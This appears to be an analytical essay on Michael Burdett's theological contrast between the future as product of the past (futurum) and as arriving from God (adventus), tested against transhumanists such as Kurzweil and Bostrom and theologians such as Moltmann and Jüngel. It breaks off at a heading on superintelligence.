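# Michael Burdett on the future as prediction, possibility and promise

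## What is Burdett's distinction, and where does it come from?

Eschatology is the part of Christian teaching about the final future of people and the world. Transhumanism is a movement that aims to overcome human limits, including ageing and death, through technology. Both make large claims about humanity's future, and theologians have been comparing them for a couple of decades. Michael Burdett, a theologian at the University of Nottingham, thinks most of these comparisons fail to ask where each side thinks the future comes from. He asks this before asking whether resurrection or a computer upload is the better hope.

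Burdett has degrees in engineering, physics and theology. According to a University of Oxford profile, he worked for several years in aerospace and robotics at a firm with NASA contracts. He first made his argument in an Oxford doctoral thesis, *The God of possibility and promise* (2012), and then in a book, *Eschatology and the Technological Future* (2015).

Burdett calls the book's target "technological futurism", a picture of the future as full of technology and brought about by it. The term covers dystopias as well as utopias, and he notes that its forms differ a good deal from one another. He treats transhumanism as an extreme version.

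Prominent transhumanists define transhumanism differently. Peters (2019), in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*, quotes two of them. Max More describes a family of philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form. Nick Bostrom describes an interdisciplinary approach to evaluating technologies that might either threaten civilization or remove basic human limits. More's definition sets out a goal to pursue, while Bostrom's could include someone who is mostly worried about these technologies. Burdett's usage is closer to More's. He prefers "transhumanism" to "posthumanism" because "post" only means that something comes after the human, whereas "trans" means that the human is something to transcend.

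### Two Latin words

Burdett distinguishes between two senses of the future, which he calls *futurum* and *adventus*. *Futurum* is the future that develops out of present conditions and forces, and he pictures it as driven from behind. *Adventus* is the future that comes or arrives, which he pictures as driven by what is ahead and as one that "beckons".

A farmer who estimates next year's harvest from the seed, the soil and the usual rainfall is thinking in terms of *futurum*, because the estimate uses only what already exists or has been recorded. Someone who waits for a friend to visit is thinking more in terms of *adventus*, since nothing in the house will make the friend arrive. The analogy is imperfect because the friend's visit still has ordinary causes in another town, whereas the theological version involves a God who is not one of the world's causes.

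Burdett says that *adventus* makes no claim that the future is the *sole* product of past and present. Someone who believes in *adventus* can therefore accept that interest rates, chip factories and human decisions all shape the coming century, but rejects the further claim that nothing can happen except what such things produce.

Burdett supports the distinction between *futurum* and *adventus* with the claim that English "future" descends from *futurum*, while the German word for future, *Zukunft*, comes from *adventus*. In fact, *Zukunft* is a translation of *adventus*, built from German parts that mean "coming toward". The etymology illustrates the distinction well but provides very little evidence. German trend forecasters call their field *Zukunftsforschung*, yet they extrapolate from present data as other forecasters do. The vocabulary shows that people have had two ideas of the future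 available, but not which one is true.

### Moltmann's argument

Burdett credits the pair to two theologians, Jürgen Moltmann and Ted Peters. Moltmann, a German Protestant, made his name with *Theology of Hope* in 1964. In *The Coming of God*, Moltmann (1996) states the contrast briefly under the heading "Future or Advent?", where *futurum* means what will be and *adventus* means what is coming.

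Moltmann's case against *futurum* is that a future which develops out of the past and present can contain only what is already latent in them. The world is "pregnant with future", a phrase he takes from Leibniz, so the future can't bring anything astonishingly new. Whatever comes into being this way also passes out of being, and everything eventually becomes past. Moltmann concludes that the future, understood this way, gives no special reason for hope.

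That argument contains two independent complaints. The complaint about novelty depends on a stricter sense of "new" than "surprising". A process can follow entirely from its starting conditions and still surprise everyone, as the evolution of giraffes would have surprised anyone who had seen the early Earth. By "new", Moltmann means something that history does not contain even in seed. The Hebrew Bible has a verb for creating such things, *barah*, which it uses only of God. The complaint about passing away doesn't depend on this stricter sense. If everything in a process perishes, even a splendid future produced by that process will perish too.

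Moltmann developed this argument partly against Ernst Bloch, a Marxist philosopher whom he admired and who had tried to ground hope in the unfinished tendencies of history. Moltmann replies in a note that Bloch's "not yet" inevitably turns into a "no longer", and that a hope based on history's direction fails in the face of death. This background is useful to Burdett because it shows that the distinction was already a criticism of secular hope in general before anyone applied it to transhumanists.

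Moltmann's account of *adventus* starts from the Book of Revelation, which calls God the one who is, who was and who *is to come*. A Greek reader would expect the eternal God to be the one who was, who is and who *will be*. Moltmann takes the change of verb to mean that God's future is God's approach to the world, and that the world's future depends on that approach. He connects *adventus* with the Greek *parousia*, an ordinary word for arrival or presence, which he says the New Testament reserves for Christ's coming in glory. Luther translated it as *Zukunft Christi*, the future coming of Christ.

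Moltmann separates two levels so that this isn't misread as backward causation, in which the year 3000 acts on the year 2000. In everyday experience there is past, present and future time, and future time has no special power. At a deeper level, he treats the future as the condition that makes time possible at all. He argues that reality emerges from potentiality and never turns back into it, so the future always exceeds what has already become real. The "ahead" in *adventus* belongs to this second level. One can fairly ask whether it makes sense to call such a source of time "the future", and a reader who doesn't already believe in God may find that the argument relies heavily on that word.

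There is also a worry that no one could recognise, or hope for, a future wholly unlike the present. An abstract on the Evangelical Theological Society website, for a paper titled *Hope and the Future of Humanity*, attributes this objection to the theologian Kevin Hector. Moltmann had already seen the problem. He says the new gathers up the old and creates it again, rather than growing out of it or replacing it with something else. His model is the resurrection, in which the raised Christ is the same person as the crucified one, although nothing in a dead body was going to develop into a living one. The Hebrew prophets likewise described the new thing in familiar images, such as a new Exodus or a new covenant. This continuity gives the hope some recognisable content, but it also makes the whole position depend heavily on the resurrection, which Moltmann himself says has no analogy in history.

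### Peters, and the scale between the two

Ted Peters, a Lutheran theologian in Berkeley, California, offers a gentler version in *Eschatology* (Peters, 2001). He uses the image of being drawn from ahead, though not the Latin words. He writes that to be is to have a future, and that everything in the cosmos experiences the power of being as a draw toward what it has not yet become. On his account, the first thing God did for the universe was to give it a future.

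Peters explained the Latin terms *futurum* and *adventus* in *H+ 2* (2022), a column for the religion website Patheos. The column is a short, clear statement of what he means, but it appeared seven years after Burdett's book, so Burdett can't have borrowed from it. *Futurum* is progress, the future people make out of resources from the past. *Adventus* is the dimension of the future that only God can create. Peters adds an idea missing from Moltmann's contrast, that *adventus* loosens the grip of past causes at every moment and so makes human creativity possible. He therefore sees technological progress as real and welcome, and is happy to thank transhumanists for any improvements they deliver. He only wants them to regard those improvements as penultimate.

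The two theologians whom Burdett follows use these two concepts of the future differently. Moltmann allows Christian eschatology to use only one of them, and he considers a "futurist eschatology" a contradiction in terms. Peters thinks both kinds of future occur together.

Burdett treats the pair as a gradient, with technological futurism towards one end and religious accounts of the future at the other. Secular accounts rely on *futurum*, others appeal to God's action and hold to *adventus*, and an account can fall somewhere in between. He also calls the two approaches a "heuristic", meaning a rough guide for thinking.

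This answers the obvious complaint that Burdett forces every thinker into one of two boxes. His treatment of the French Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin is an example. According to Eppinette's review of *Eschatology and the Technological Future*, Teilhard mixes the two, because he has human work building toward the future while Christ pulls the cosmos forward. Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technology, is at the far end of the scale, because he thinks only God's breaking in can undo our subjection to technology. Burdett reads transhumanism as solidly *futurum*, although Eppinette notes that transhumanists don't use the word.

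Even with this scale, the claim that transhumanists think in terms of *futurum* may be true only by definition. Burdett defines technological futurism as a largely secular view that gives priority to the future as a product of forces in the present, which is *futurum*. If transhumanism is by definition an extreme technological futurism, it follows that transhumanists think this way. The claim is informative only if it rests on what particular transhumanists wrote.

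### Prediction, possibility and promise

The basic contrast has two sides, *futurum* and *adventus*, although the title of this report uses three terms. "Prediction" is a plain English label for *futurum*, not Burdett's own term. "Possibility" and "promise" both belong to *adventus*, and Burdett uses them in the titles of his thesis and his book's eighth chapter.

"Prediction" fits *futurum* well enough, because anyone who thinks present conditions produce the future has a reason to study those conditions to predict it. But *futurum* is a claim about where the future comes from, and a person can hold it without being able or willing to forecast. Weather, for example, is the product of earlier weather, yet nobody can forecast it a year ahead. So an expert who says "we can't know what AI will do to us" has not thereby said anything about *adventus*.

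Burdett uses "possibility" to mean what God can bring about beyond what the actual world already contains. A promise is a future that a personal God has pledged, and it rests on that God's faithfulness. In the abstract of *The God of possibility and promise*, Burdett says that possibility allows for the radically new, which he thinks transhumanism cannot do. He also says that promise protects certain human virtues, because it makes relations between persons ultimate, whereas transhumanism makes self-transcendence ultimate.

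Burdett needs both possibility and promise. If God could do anything but had promised nothing, people would have as much reason for dread as for hope. A promise from someone limited to the world's existing resources could be fulfilled only as far as those resources allowed.

### What Burdett is trying to show

In the book, Burdett tries to work out how much of technological futurism, and of transhumanism in particular, Christians can take into their own tradition. He expects to find harmony as well as deficiency, and he isn't hostile to technology. He argues that Christian eschatology gives a more robust account of the future than technological futurism does.

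In the weaker form of his argument, Christian eschatology can correct transhumanist ideas of the future. In the stronger form, it can supply a "counterreligious narrative", a rival story on the same religious scale, which allows a radical hope that technological futurisms can't offer by themselves.

These aims require different amounts of proof. To offer a corrective, Burdett needs to show that transhumanists assume something questionable about where the future comes from, and an atheist could agree with him about that. To offer a rival narrative, he needs to show much more, because if there is no God who can bring about the radically new, the Christian story's bigger hope is unfounded. Burdett says he writes from within Christianity and doesn't presume to speak for other faiths. Readers who share his standpoint will grant much of what the rival narrative requires, but other readers can still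 take the corrective seriously.

The book has three parts. The first is a history of dreaming about technology, from Francis Bacon and the Russian thinker N. F. Fedorov through American utopias and science fiction to the contemporary figures Ray Kurzweil, Martin Rees and Nick Bostrom. Burdett describes a long drift from *adventus* to *futurum*, in which people came to expect from their own efforts a future they had once expected from God. The second looks at how Teilhard, the optimist, and Ellul, the pessimist, responded to technology as Christians. In the third, Burdett turns to philosophy, chiefly Martin Heidegger's, and then builds his own response from work by Richard Kearney, Eberhard Jüngel and Moltmann.

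## Do transhumanists really treat the future as a product of the past?

Burdett bases his reading of transhumanism on the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the cosmologist Martin Rees and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to Eppinette's review, Burdett finds that, despite their differences, all three think that the question of the future is overridingly important, that both biological and technological evolution can reshape humanity, and that the future is entirely a product of the past.

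The first two points are easy to grant for most transhumanists. In *Creatures Bound For Glory*, Burdett and Lorrimar call transhumanism "entirely future-oriented" and say it expresses unhappiness with human beings as they are now. Their main example is Bostrom, who wants people to think better, feel better and live in good health for hundreds or even thousands of years. He knows surveys find little enthusiasm for much longer lives, and suspects people imagine spending the extra years in decline. But someone could share all these wishes and have no opinion about whether anything besides past causes shapes the future. Burdett's argument depends on the third point, and Kurzweil provides the best evidence for it.

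### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, each stage produces more capable methods that help to produce the next stage, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. Success also attracts more money and effort, which increases the growth rate itself.

Kurzweil gives a simple model of computing. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. More knowledge therefore leads to better computers, which add to knowledge faster, so both grow exponentially. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the growth is faster still.

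Kurzweil estimates that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every decade. The following illustration, which is not his own working, measures progress in years at the rate of 2000 and assumes that the rate doubles at the start of each decade. The first decade, at twice the 2000 rate, gives 20 years of progress. The second, at four times that rate, gives 40, and the next five years, at eight times, give another 40. That makes a century of progress in 25 calendar years, which is Kurzweil's figure. Ten decades give 20,460 years, close to his claim that the twenty-first century will see about twenty thousand years of progress. This method overstates progress, because it applies to each whole decade a rate reached only at its end. If the rate rises smoothly, a century of progress takes about 30 years, and the twenty-first century sees nearly 15,000 years of progress.

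The law also depends on new methods continuing to arrive. Kurzweil accepts that any particular method follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. He expected Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he counts it as the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth. His evidence is a plot of 49 twentieth-century machines, in which computing speed per dollar doubled every three years at first and every year by the end. He adds that the resources behind this growth are "relatively unbounded", because each stage provides better tools for the next, and human ingenuity and changing markets keep creating new options.

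Four successful shifts from one method to the next are evidence that a fifth will succeed, but they don't guarantee it. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess objects that nobody can sustain exponential growth in practice. He is responding to a passage in *The Singularity Is Near* where Kurzweil (2005) says that people will make twenty years' worth of progress in the fourteen years to 2014, and the same again in the next seven. If those intervals kept halving, they would add up to only 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But Kurzweil thinks that growth rates will stay finite, so he can't mean that the halving goes on forever.

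Burdett's claim is about how Kurzweil thinks, so it doesn't depend on whether the law is true. Every input to Kurzweil's model already exists, and today's knowledge, today's spending and a few constants determine all the later values. Kurzweil still leaves room for surprise in the details. He describes each point on his curves as an intense human drama of innovation and competition, and finds it remarkable that such chaotic processes produce such smooth trends.

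Even the singularity, the future period when technological change becomes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life, is a clear case of *futurum* because it is continuous with what comes before it. Kurzweil calls it a rupture in the fabric of human history, but adds that mathematically there is no rupture, and that it only looks like one to people whose minds are still as limited as ours.

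### Moravec's robots

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks in a similar way, though he is not one of Burdett's three main cases. DeLashmutt (2006), in *A Better Life Through Information Technology*, discusses him with Kurzweil and the physicist Frank Tipler. Moravec thinks humans have been part biological and part technological since the first stone tools. Evolution fitted our brains for villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but we now live in cities of millions of strangers. His solution is to hand over more and more of our thinking and acting to machines, until we leave our bodies behind. He thinks this is possible because he regards a person as a pattern, which could move from a brain to a computer as software moves between machines.

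DeLashmutt reads Moravec as seeing a continuum from stone tools through today's robots to our "mind children", although Moravec calls this future "postbiological" and even "supernatural", which suggests a break with the past. DeLashmutt calls this kind of writing "speculative science" and says it puts the future on "a trajectory that is set by the present". He thinks science fiction writers can instead imagine another world and look back at ours from there.

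DeLashmutt also notices that Moravec's future, like the Christian kingdom of God, is partly present now and complete only later, except that Moravec relies on human technology to complete it.

DeLashmutt's critique is less reliable on Kurzweil. He claims that Kurzweil bases all of his speculation on Moore's Law continuing, but Kurzweil had predicted its end in the 2001 essay. This mistake makes Kurzweil look easier to refute than he is. Kurzweil trusts the whole process of technological development to replace any technology that stops improving, which takes much more trust than expecting one technology to keep improving.

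### Where the trust in progress came from

Burdett explains this trust through history. *Between Bioconservatism and transhumanism* (Bardziński, 2015) reviews a collection in which Burdett discusses Francis Bacon, the English philosopher of science, and N. F. Fedorov. Bacon hoped his new science would reduce the effects of the Fall, humanity's original lapse into sin, and strengthen human dominion over the world. Fedorov considered death the ultimate enemy and thought Christians should aim to resurrect the dead through technology. Later, technological utopias and science fiction spread the idea of a world transformed by machines, and Burdett sees transhumanism as an extreme continuation of that tradition.

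In the book, hope moves from God to human effort. In the chapter that Bardziński reviews, though, Burdett uses Bacon and Fedorov to show that Christians have often had no particular problem with enhancing human beings. Both accounts can be true, but the second complicates the first. Fedorov still believed in the resurrection, but he gave people the job of carrying it out. So some of the movement toward human effort happened inside Christianity, among people who thought they were doing God's work.

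Hughes (2010), a transhumanist, tells a similar history in *Problems of Transhumanism*. He says that Enlightenment thinkers turned the Christian expectation of a kingdom of heaven on earth into a belief that humanity could keep improving itself. In a book published posthumously in 1795, the Marquis de Condorcet wrote that only a general cataclysm could reverse progress, and he hoped that people would one day die only from extraordinary accidents or a very slow decay. Hughes points out that this belief in progress also broke with Christian tradition, which mostly expected little to change until Christ's return.

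Burdett calls the modern version a myth of progress. By "myth" he means a story that expresses a group's deepest concerns and shapes how its members interpret the world, not a falsehood. In an essay for the Ethos Institute (2024), Roland Chia quotes him as saying that people "trust in" myths with their lives as well as their minds, and so can't discard them at a moment's notice.

Kurzweil's confidence in the future seems to rest on more than past trends. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he recalls his grandfather describing how he had handled Leonardo da Vinci's manuscripts, as if he had touched the work of God himself. Kurzweil says the religion he grew up with was a veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas. He is still convinced that for any problem people face, there is an idea that will let them overcome it and that they can find it, which no graph of computer speeds could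 establish.

Burdett also finds four religious themes in transhumanism. Salvation becomes defeating death with technology, and transcendence becomes surpassing human limits. Transformation, or glorification in Christian language, becomes changing into something posthuman. Hope becomes confidence that technology can solve present and future problems. Kurzweil's book has examples of all four, although on death he says that people will live as long as they want, which he distinguishes from living forever.

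Sherbert (2024), in *Transhumanism*, draws a stronger conclusion from such parallels and calls transhumanism a survival of Christian ideology in secular form. The shared themes can't establish this by themselves, because people who had never heard of Christianity also wanted to escape death. The themes show how much transhumanists want from the future, but not where they think it comes from. Whether ordinary causes are enough to produce the future someone expects matters much more if they expect to be rescued from death than if they expect a better phone next year.

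### Bostrom, Rees and the objection from uncertainty

Burdett's reading doesn't fit his other two cases, who don't reason like Kurzweil. Bostrom is at least as well known for worrying about the future as for looking forward to it. Hecker, in *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, credits him with introducing existential risk research, the study of dangers to humanity as a whole. In 2001 Bostrom sorted the ways human existence could end into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". According to Hughes, the list includes futures in which our descendants evolve into a dead end. Bostrom can't make such a list by extending a trend line, because he has to ask what would happen under various conditions and which outcomes people could still prevent.

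Bostrom has also criticised trend lines directly. Hughes quotes him warning that even if technology has usually made things better so far, we shouldn't uncritically assume it always will. Max More has said that the change from human to posthuman is highly likely but not inevitable, and that it will take hard work, some wisdom and luck. In 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ replaced part of its declaration with a passage that says "not all change is progress" and makes reducing existential risks an urgent priority. If the myth of progress is the belief that progress is inevitable, these transhumanists have publicly rejected it. Hughes thinks many others in the movement still hold it, and regards Kurzweil's followers as a clear example.

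Rees fits even less well. He is best known in this debate for *Our Final Century* (2003), in which he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. Burdett and Lorrimar say the core identifying feature of transhumanism is that it advocates transforming humans through technology. Someone can expect such changes, and even find them fascinating, without advocating them. By that test, Rees looks more like a scientist who writes about the same future than a member of the movement.

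The singularity raises a further difficulty, because many people use the word to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. They compare it to a black hole, whose event horizon hides whatever lies inside. Kurzweil thinks we can say meaningful things about life after the singularity, though he admits that in the 1980s he found it hard to see past the arrival of superhuman machines. He opens one section of the 2005 book with a line from Michael Anissimov, who doesn't seem to predict the future from the present, since he expects "a fundamental discontinuity" whose results he can't begin to predict.

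I think the objection fails, though, and Anissimov's sentence shows why.

He attributes the discontinuity to people creating the first transhuman intelligence, which then improves itself. He doesn't know what will follow, but he thinks it will result from something humans built. Bostrom's disasters are similar. An asteroid that will one day hit the Earth may already be on its way, and the collision would surprise everyone even though all its causes are in the present world. These futures are uncertain, like next year's weather, but they can still result entirely from present causes.

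The reply needs one adjustment, because the future isn't "entirely" a product of the past if some events happen by pure chance or if people make free choices that the past doesn't settle. More's appeal to determination and luck allows for both. Burdett can instead say that transhumanists expect nothing from outside the world's own causes, choices and accidents. That is close to the wording in *The God of possibility and promise*, where he contrasts their view with a Christian future that doesn't depend only on what is actual.

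With that adjustment, Burdett's third point is probably true of Kurzweil, Bostrom and Rees, but also of nearly everyone else who doesn't expect God to act. An atheist who dislikes transhumanism and spends her life restoring wetlands has the same view of where the future comes from. Kurzweil differs from her because he is confident that the process will deliver something like salvation. Bostrom doesn't share that confidence, so Burdett can't accuse him of naive optimism. He can only say that Bostrom has nothing else to hope in if the world's own resources turn out not to be enough, and Bostrom might well agree.

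## What do possibility and promise add to prediction?

If the world's own resources may not be enough, Burdett has to say what else people can hope in. He starts with Teilhard, who saw people and Christ as working toward the same future, and Ellul, who thought only God could free people from technology. Teilhard expected the universe to converge on what he called the Omega Point, a final union with God. According to Villegas's Boston University dissertation, *The desire to upload* (2023), Teilhard thought this would happen before the cosmos collapsed and so would save it from heat death. Ellul was much gloomier and, according to the Evangelical Theological Society abstract on hope, believed that the hope of eternity can enter only once human hope has run out.

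Burdett says in *The God of possibility and promise* that Teilhard and Ellul both considered a technological future without the Christian God dangerous. His own proposal takes from Teilhard a reason to think that building things can serve God's future, and from Ellul a reason to doubt that builders can rescue themselves. These ideas are hard to reconcile, because if only God's intervention helps, the human work that Teilhard prized matters much less. Neither thinker explains how something could happen that the present world doesn't already have the potential to produce, so Burdett turns to philosophy for an explanation.

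### Possibility

Most of us think that what is possible depends on what already exists. An acorn can become an oak and a pebble can't, because of what each is now. *In God Only One Infinite Act Can Be Thought* (Dalferth, 2015) traces this view to Aristotle, for whom a possibility always belongs to something actual. Christian thinkers found that this explained change within the world but not the creation of the world from nothing, since before creation no created thing existed that could become the world. Medieval theologians such as Duns Scotus therefore located possibilities in the mind of God. On their view, what can happen depends on what God can do, not on what the world already contains.

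The German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave the priority of possibility a modern form in *Being and Time* (1927), where he wrote that possibility stands higher than actuality. He was writing mainly about human existence. A person is never just a collection of present facts, because she is always living toward things she might do or become. His hardest case is death, which gives a person nothing to make actual, since once it comes she can no longer be anything. If she pictures her own funeral, she has replaced the possibility with an imagined event. A man of sixty can learn from an actuary's estimate how likely he is to die this year, but not how to live as someone who is going to die.

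Richard Kearney, an Irish philosopher at Boston College, tries to bring Heidegger's account of possibility closer to belief in a God who raises the dead. Kearney (2004), in *Hermeneutics of the Possible God*, points out that by 1947 Heidegger was describing possibility as a gift of Being itself, a "quiet power" that lets things be what they are. Heidegger denied that he meant either logical possibility or the potential inside a thing. Kearney hears echoes of Christian theology in this, but he admits that Heidegger never identifies this power with God. So Heidegger can help Burdett say that the possible exceeds the actual, but he doesn't give Burdett any reason to expect a resurrection.

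Kearney himself applies the idea to God. He starts from Jesus's saying in the Gospel of Mark that what is impossible for humans is possible for God, and notes that the Greek word *dunamis* means both "power" and "possibility". He then retranslates the name that God gives to Moses, usually "I am who am", as "I am who may be". On this reading, God promises to come but can't become fully present in history unless people respond. Kearney quotes Etty Hillesum, a victim of the Holocaust, who wrote that God could not help her and her companions, and that they had to help God. He calls his proposal a "poetic conjecture".

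Eberhard Jüngel, a German Protestant theologian, leaves far more to God. *The Possible* (2006), a blog post on Jüngel, quotes an essay in which he says that whatever people can make out of the past and present belongs to actuality, even if it doesn't exist yet. He thinks people make a future by transforming what is already there, but only God creates possibilities from nothing. A mind running on a computer in 2060, however astonishing, would not be a new possibility in Jüngel's sense, because people would have made it from what they had.

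Jüngel's reason comes from the doctrine of justification, the teaching that God makes sinners righteous when they can't make themselves righteous. Their righteousness therefore doesn't develop out of anything in their present state. Jüngel accepts that science and history have to reason from the actual. He objects only when theologians let that kind of reasoning decide what God can do.

Burdett uses both Kearney and Jüngel, although they disagree about what people contribute. For Kearney, God needs people to respond, so the hoped-for future could fail because nobody does. That would make it about as fragile as any other project that depends on people. Jüngel holds that sinners have nothing to offer. If he is right, the future is much safer, but it's harder to see how building a hospital relates to it.

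Dalferth reports another objection, from Immanuel Kant, that if everything were merely possible, possibility itself would have no ground, so something actual has to come first. I don't think this defeats Burdett's argument, since he only needs possibility to exceed what the *world* contains, and an actual God could ground it. Dalferth himself holds a similar view, that God keeps opening possibilities that the present state of things doesn't imply. But the objection does show that Heidegger's phrase proves little on its own, because without God the world has only the possibilities it can supply for itself.

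### Promise

In *Theology of Hope*, Moltmann defines a promise as a declaration announcing a reality that doesn't exist yet. When God makes the promise, that reality doesn't have to develop out of anything in the present. Moltmann pays particular attention to the interval between making a promise and keeping it, when people can obey or disobey, and hope or give up. The prophecies of Cassandra, the Trojan seer in Greek myth, by contrast, leave people nothing to do but wait for their fate. He also thinks that nobody can work out a timetable from God's promises, because God keeps them freely and may surprise the people who received them.

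His best example is Israel's arrival in Canaan. God had promised the Israelites' ancestors land and many descendants. Once the tribes had both, the promise seemed to be finished, and the local gods were better suited to farmers than a God of the wilderness. Moltmann asks why Israel kept the old God anyway. (The prophets complain that many Israelites did not, so his question applies best to the tradition that survived.) He answers that Israel took the land as confirming and enlarging the promise. People went on hoping for more than any event had given them, and Moltmann says that this "overspill" comes from a God whom no historical event exhausts.

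Burdett's account of promise follows the same pattern. According to Eppinette's review of Burdett, God often fulfils promises in unexpected ways, which then point to further possibilities.

### A forecast and a promise

Suppose an analyst forecasts that a drug to halt Parkinson's disease will reach patients by the end of 2035. She bases the forecast on the number of drugs in trials, how often such drugs succeed and how long regulators usually take. Also suppose that the sister of a man with Parkinson's promises him that he will never have to face the illness alone. Her promise rests on her character and her ability to keep it.

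A forecast and a promise can fail in different ways. If there is no drug by 2036, the analyst's forecast was wrong, but if she gave it a 60 percent chance, one miss doesn't show that she reasoned badly. She hasn't wronged anyone unless she was careless. The sister betrays her brother if she breaks her promise by walking away, but not if she fails to keep it because she dies first.

The forecast and the promise also call for different attitudes. The brother should believe the forecast as far as the evidence supports it, and believe it less if a large trial fails. He needs to trust his sister and be patient with her, and he is entitled to complain if she lets him down. He may have imagined her driving him to appointments. If she instead moves in with him and he watches her children grow up, she has kept her word in a way neither of them pictured, and given him a life he hadn't thought to hope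 for.

Moltmann says people can lose this kind of patience through presumption, by thinking they can seize the fulfilment now, or through despair, by deciding in advance that it will never come.

The example doesn't separate promise from prediction completely, because the reasons for expecting a promised future still come from the past, even though the future itself may not. The brother trusts his sister partly because of how she has behaved for forty years, and a stranger could use the same record to forecast that she will stay. Believers likewise trust God because of things they think God has already done, above all raising Jesus.

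The comparison also raises two difficulties for Burdett. The first is that it's hard to say when anyone could find out that God's promise had been broken. The sister's promise ruled some outcomes out, so nobody would accept it if she left her brother in a neglected care home and called this an unexpected fulfilment. God's promise also rules something out, since a future in which the dead simply stay dead would break it. But Moltmann's God can surprise people and has set no date, and believers may reinterpret the promise after a disappointment. Moltmann even calls disappointment over delays superficial, because it separates the promise from the God who made it. The second difficulty is that people can doubt that God exists or made the promise, while nobody doubts that the sister exists or that she said what she said.

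### Relationship and finitude

Burdett thinks a promise changes what people should want most, as well as being a way to get a good future. It puts relationships first, where transhumanists put self-transcendence, or going beyond one's present limits. This is why he expects it to protect human virtues.

A promise takes two people. The one who receives it has to trust someone he doesn't control, and the one who makes it has to stay faithful when keeping it becomes inconvenient. Reviewing Burdett, Drees suggests adding gratitude to the hope and promise that Burdett emphasises, and contrasts all three with control. Someone whose highest aim is self-transcendence can still love his wife, but if he wants the next upgrade and she doesn't, by his own ranking of values he should go ahead without her.

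Many transhumanists would call this a caricature and say they want longer lives largely to have more time with the people they love. They have a point, because someone who lives for five hundred years can also keep a promise for that long. Burdett's argument works against people who rank self-transcendence above everything else, and he would have to show which transhumanists do.

Burdett also values finitude, the condition of being a limited creature, because he thinks our limits are an important part of our relationship to God. In *Death and glory in techno scientific societies*, he says that denying that everyone dies and obsessively avoiding death is "highly dangerous" and detracts from human flourishing. He thinks secular humanists as well as Christians can help correct this.

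But finitude includes depending on others, being unable to see the future, and dying. A promise requires only the first two. Moltmann, whom Burdett relies on for his account of promise, calls the resurrection hope an enemy of death and "of a world that puts up with death", a line that a transhumanist could quote with approval.

Burdett can reply that a creature who no longer dies is still a creature. Christians expect God to give eternal life to people who remain dependent on God, which is different from people making themselves invulnerable. DeLashmutt, in *Immanence for Transcendence*, adds that the physicist Frank Tipler's computerised immortality would only continue finite life in another form. Burdett's claim that transhumanists want to escape finitude is compatible with DeLashmutt's claim that their plans wouldn't let them. Burdett and Lorrimar later complained that theologians tend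 to emphasise either our status as creatures or our transformation into God's likeness, and to neglect the other. The emphasis on finitude also needs to be balanced by attention to transformation, since on its own it can sound like a defence of dying at the usual age.

### Where Pannenberg fits

The book's summary and the thesis abstract name Kearney, Jüngel and Moltmann as the sources for possibility and promise. Drees adds that the theologian George Pattison was Burdett's main inspiration. The summary, the abstract and Drees don't mention the German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, who also gave the future priority over the present. That resemblance isn't enough to show that he influenced Burdett.

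Pannenberg's idea is still a useful comparison. *Pannenberg 101* (2012) quotes an early essay in which he says that the priority of God's final future "demands a reversal also in our ontological conceptions", meaning our ideas about what it is to exist. He also thought that any true concept of God must account for the unity of all reality. First Things' *Eschatological Ontology* connects these claims by explaining that reality as a whole is unfinished, so it will be fully formed only at the end. Similarly, in August 1914 nobody could have truthfully described the fighting as the start of a four-year war, because the war's length still depended on what came later.

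That example shows that later events affect how we should describe earlier ones. Pannenberg wanted to make the stronger claim that the future determines what things are. Zehnder (2010) argues that this claim made Pannenberg's system less coherent, and that his insight about interpretation is much sounder. Burdett doesn't need the stronger claim, because people can use a promise to understand an unfinished life even if the end of the world doesn't determine what that life is.

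### How strong does God have to be?

Eppinette warns that some readers may be disappointed that Burdett uses Jüngel, whose view of God Eppinette considers very weak. He adds that Burdett criticises Jüngel for this weakness and tries to correct it. In Burdett's own version, possibility and promise both rest on the power of the Trinity.

Burdett has good reason to want a stronger God, since a promise is worth little if the one who makes it can't keep it. I think the charge of weakness fits Kearney even better than Jüngel, because Kearney's God waits for people to answer. But Kearney accepts that weakness partly to avoid saying that if all things are possible for God, then evil things are too. A God with enough power to make everything new could presumably have started earlier, so the more Burdett strengthens God to secure the promise, the more he needs to explain why God has waited.

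Dalferth offers a way around part of this problem. He says that God is one unceasing creative activity and doesn't perform separate actions. This activity opens up good possibilities for creatures even in the face of evil, which preserves most of what Burdett means by possibility. Dalferth's view does much less for promise, because Burdett needs a God who can make promises. Making a promise is a particular action, and Dalferth thinks that talk of God's particular actions only reflects how people experience God's activity.

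Villegas compares transhumanists with Teilhard and Moltmann and concludes that the real conflict is over supernaturalism, by which he means how far God intervenes in history and directs what people do. I think he is right, because someone who doesn't believe that God intervenes can admire the account of promising and still have no more to hope for than Bostrom has.

Villegas also thinks transhumanists can find common ground with Christian naturalists, who don't expect God to intervene. Those Christians would be closer to the transhumanists than to Burdett about where the future comes from. Some transhumanists also believe in God. Villegas cites a survey by Hughes in which 62 percent of transhumanists were atheist or agnostic and 24 percent called themselves religious or spiritual. Since people within each group disagree, it is only roughly right to call this a dispute between Christians and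 transhumanists.

Peters softens the contrast further. In his Patheos column he calls people "created co-creators" because God's coming future frees them to create. This answers the worry that people who wait for God will stop working. Moltmann similarly thinks hope should push people to change the world while they treat their goals as provisional. But Peters's version is awkward for Burdett, because if God's future makes all human creativity possible, it also enables an atheist engineer to design a better chip. Burdett can then no longer say that her work belongs only to *futurum*, though he can still say that she is wrong about where the future comes from.

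## What does this imply for hopes placed in superintelligence?

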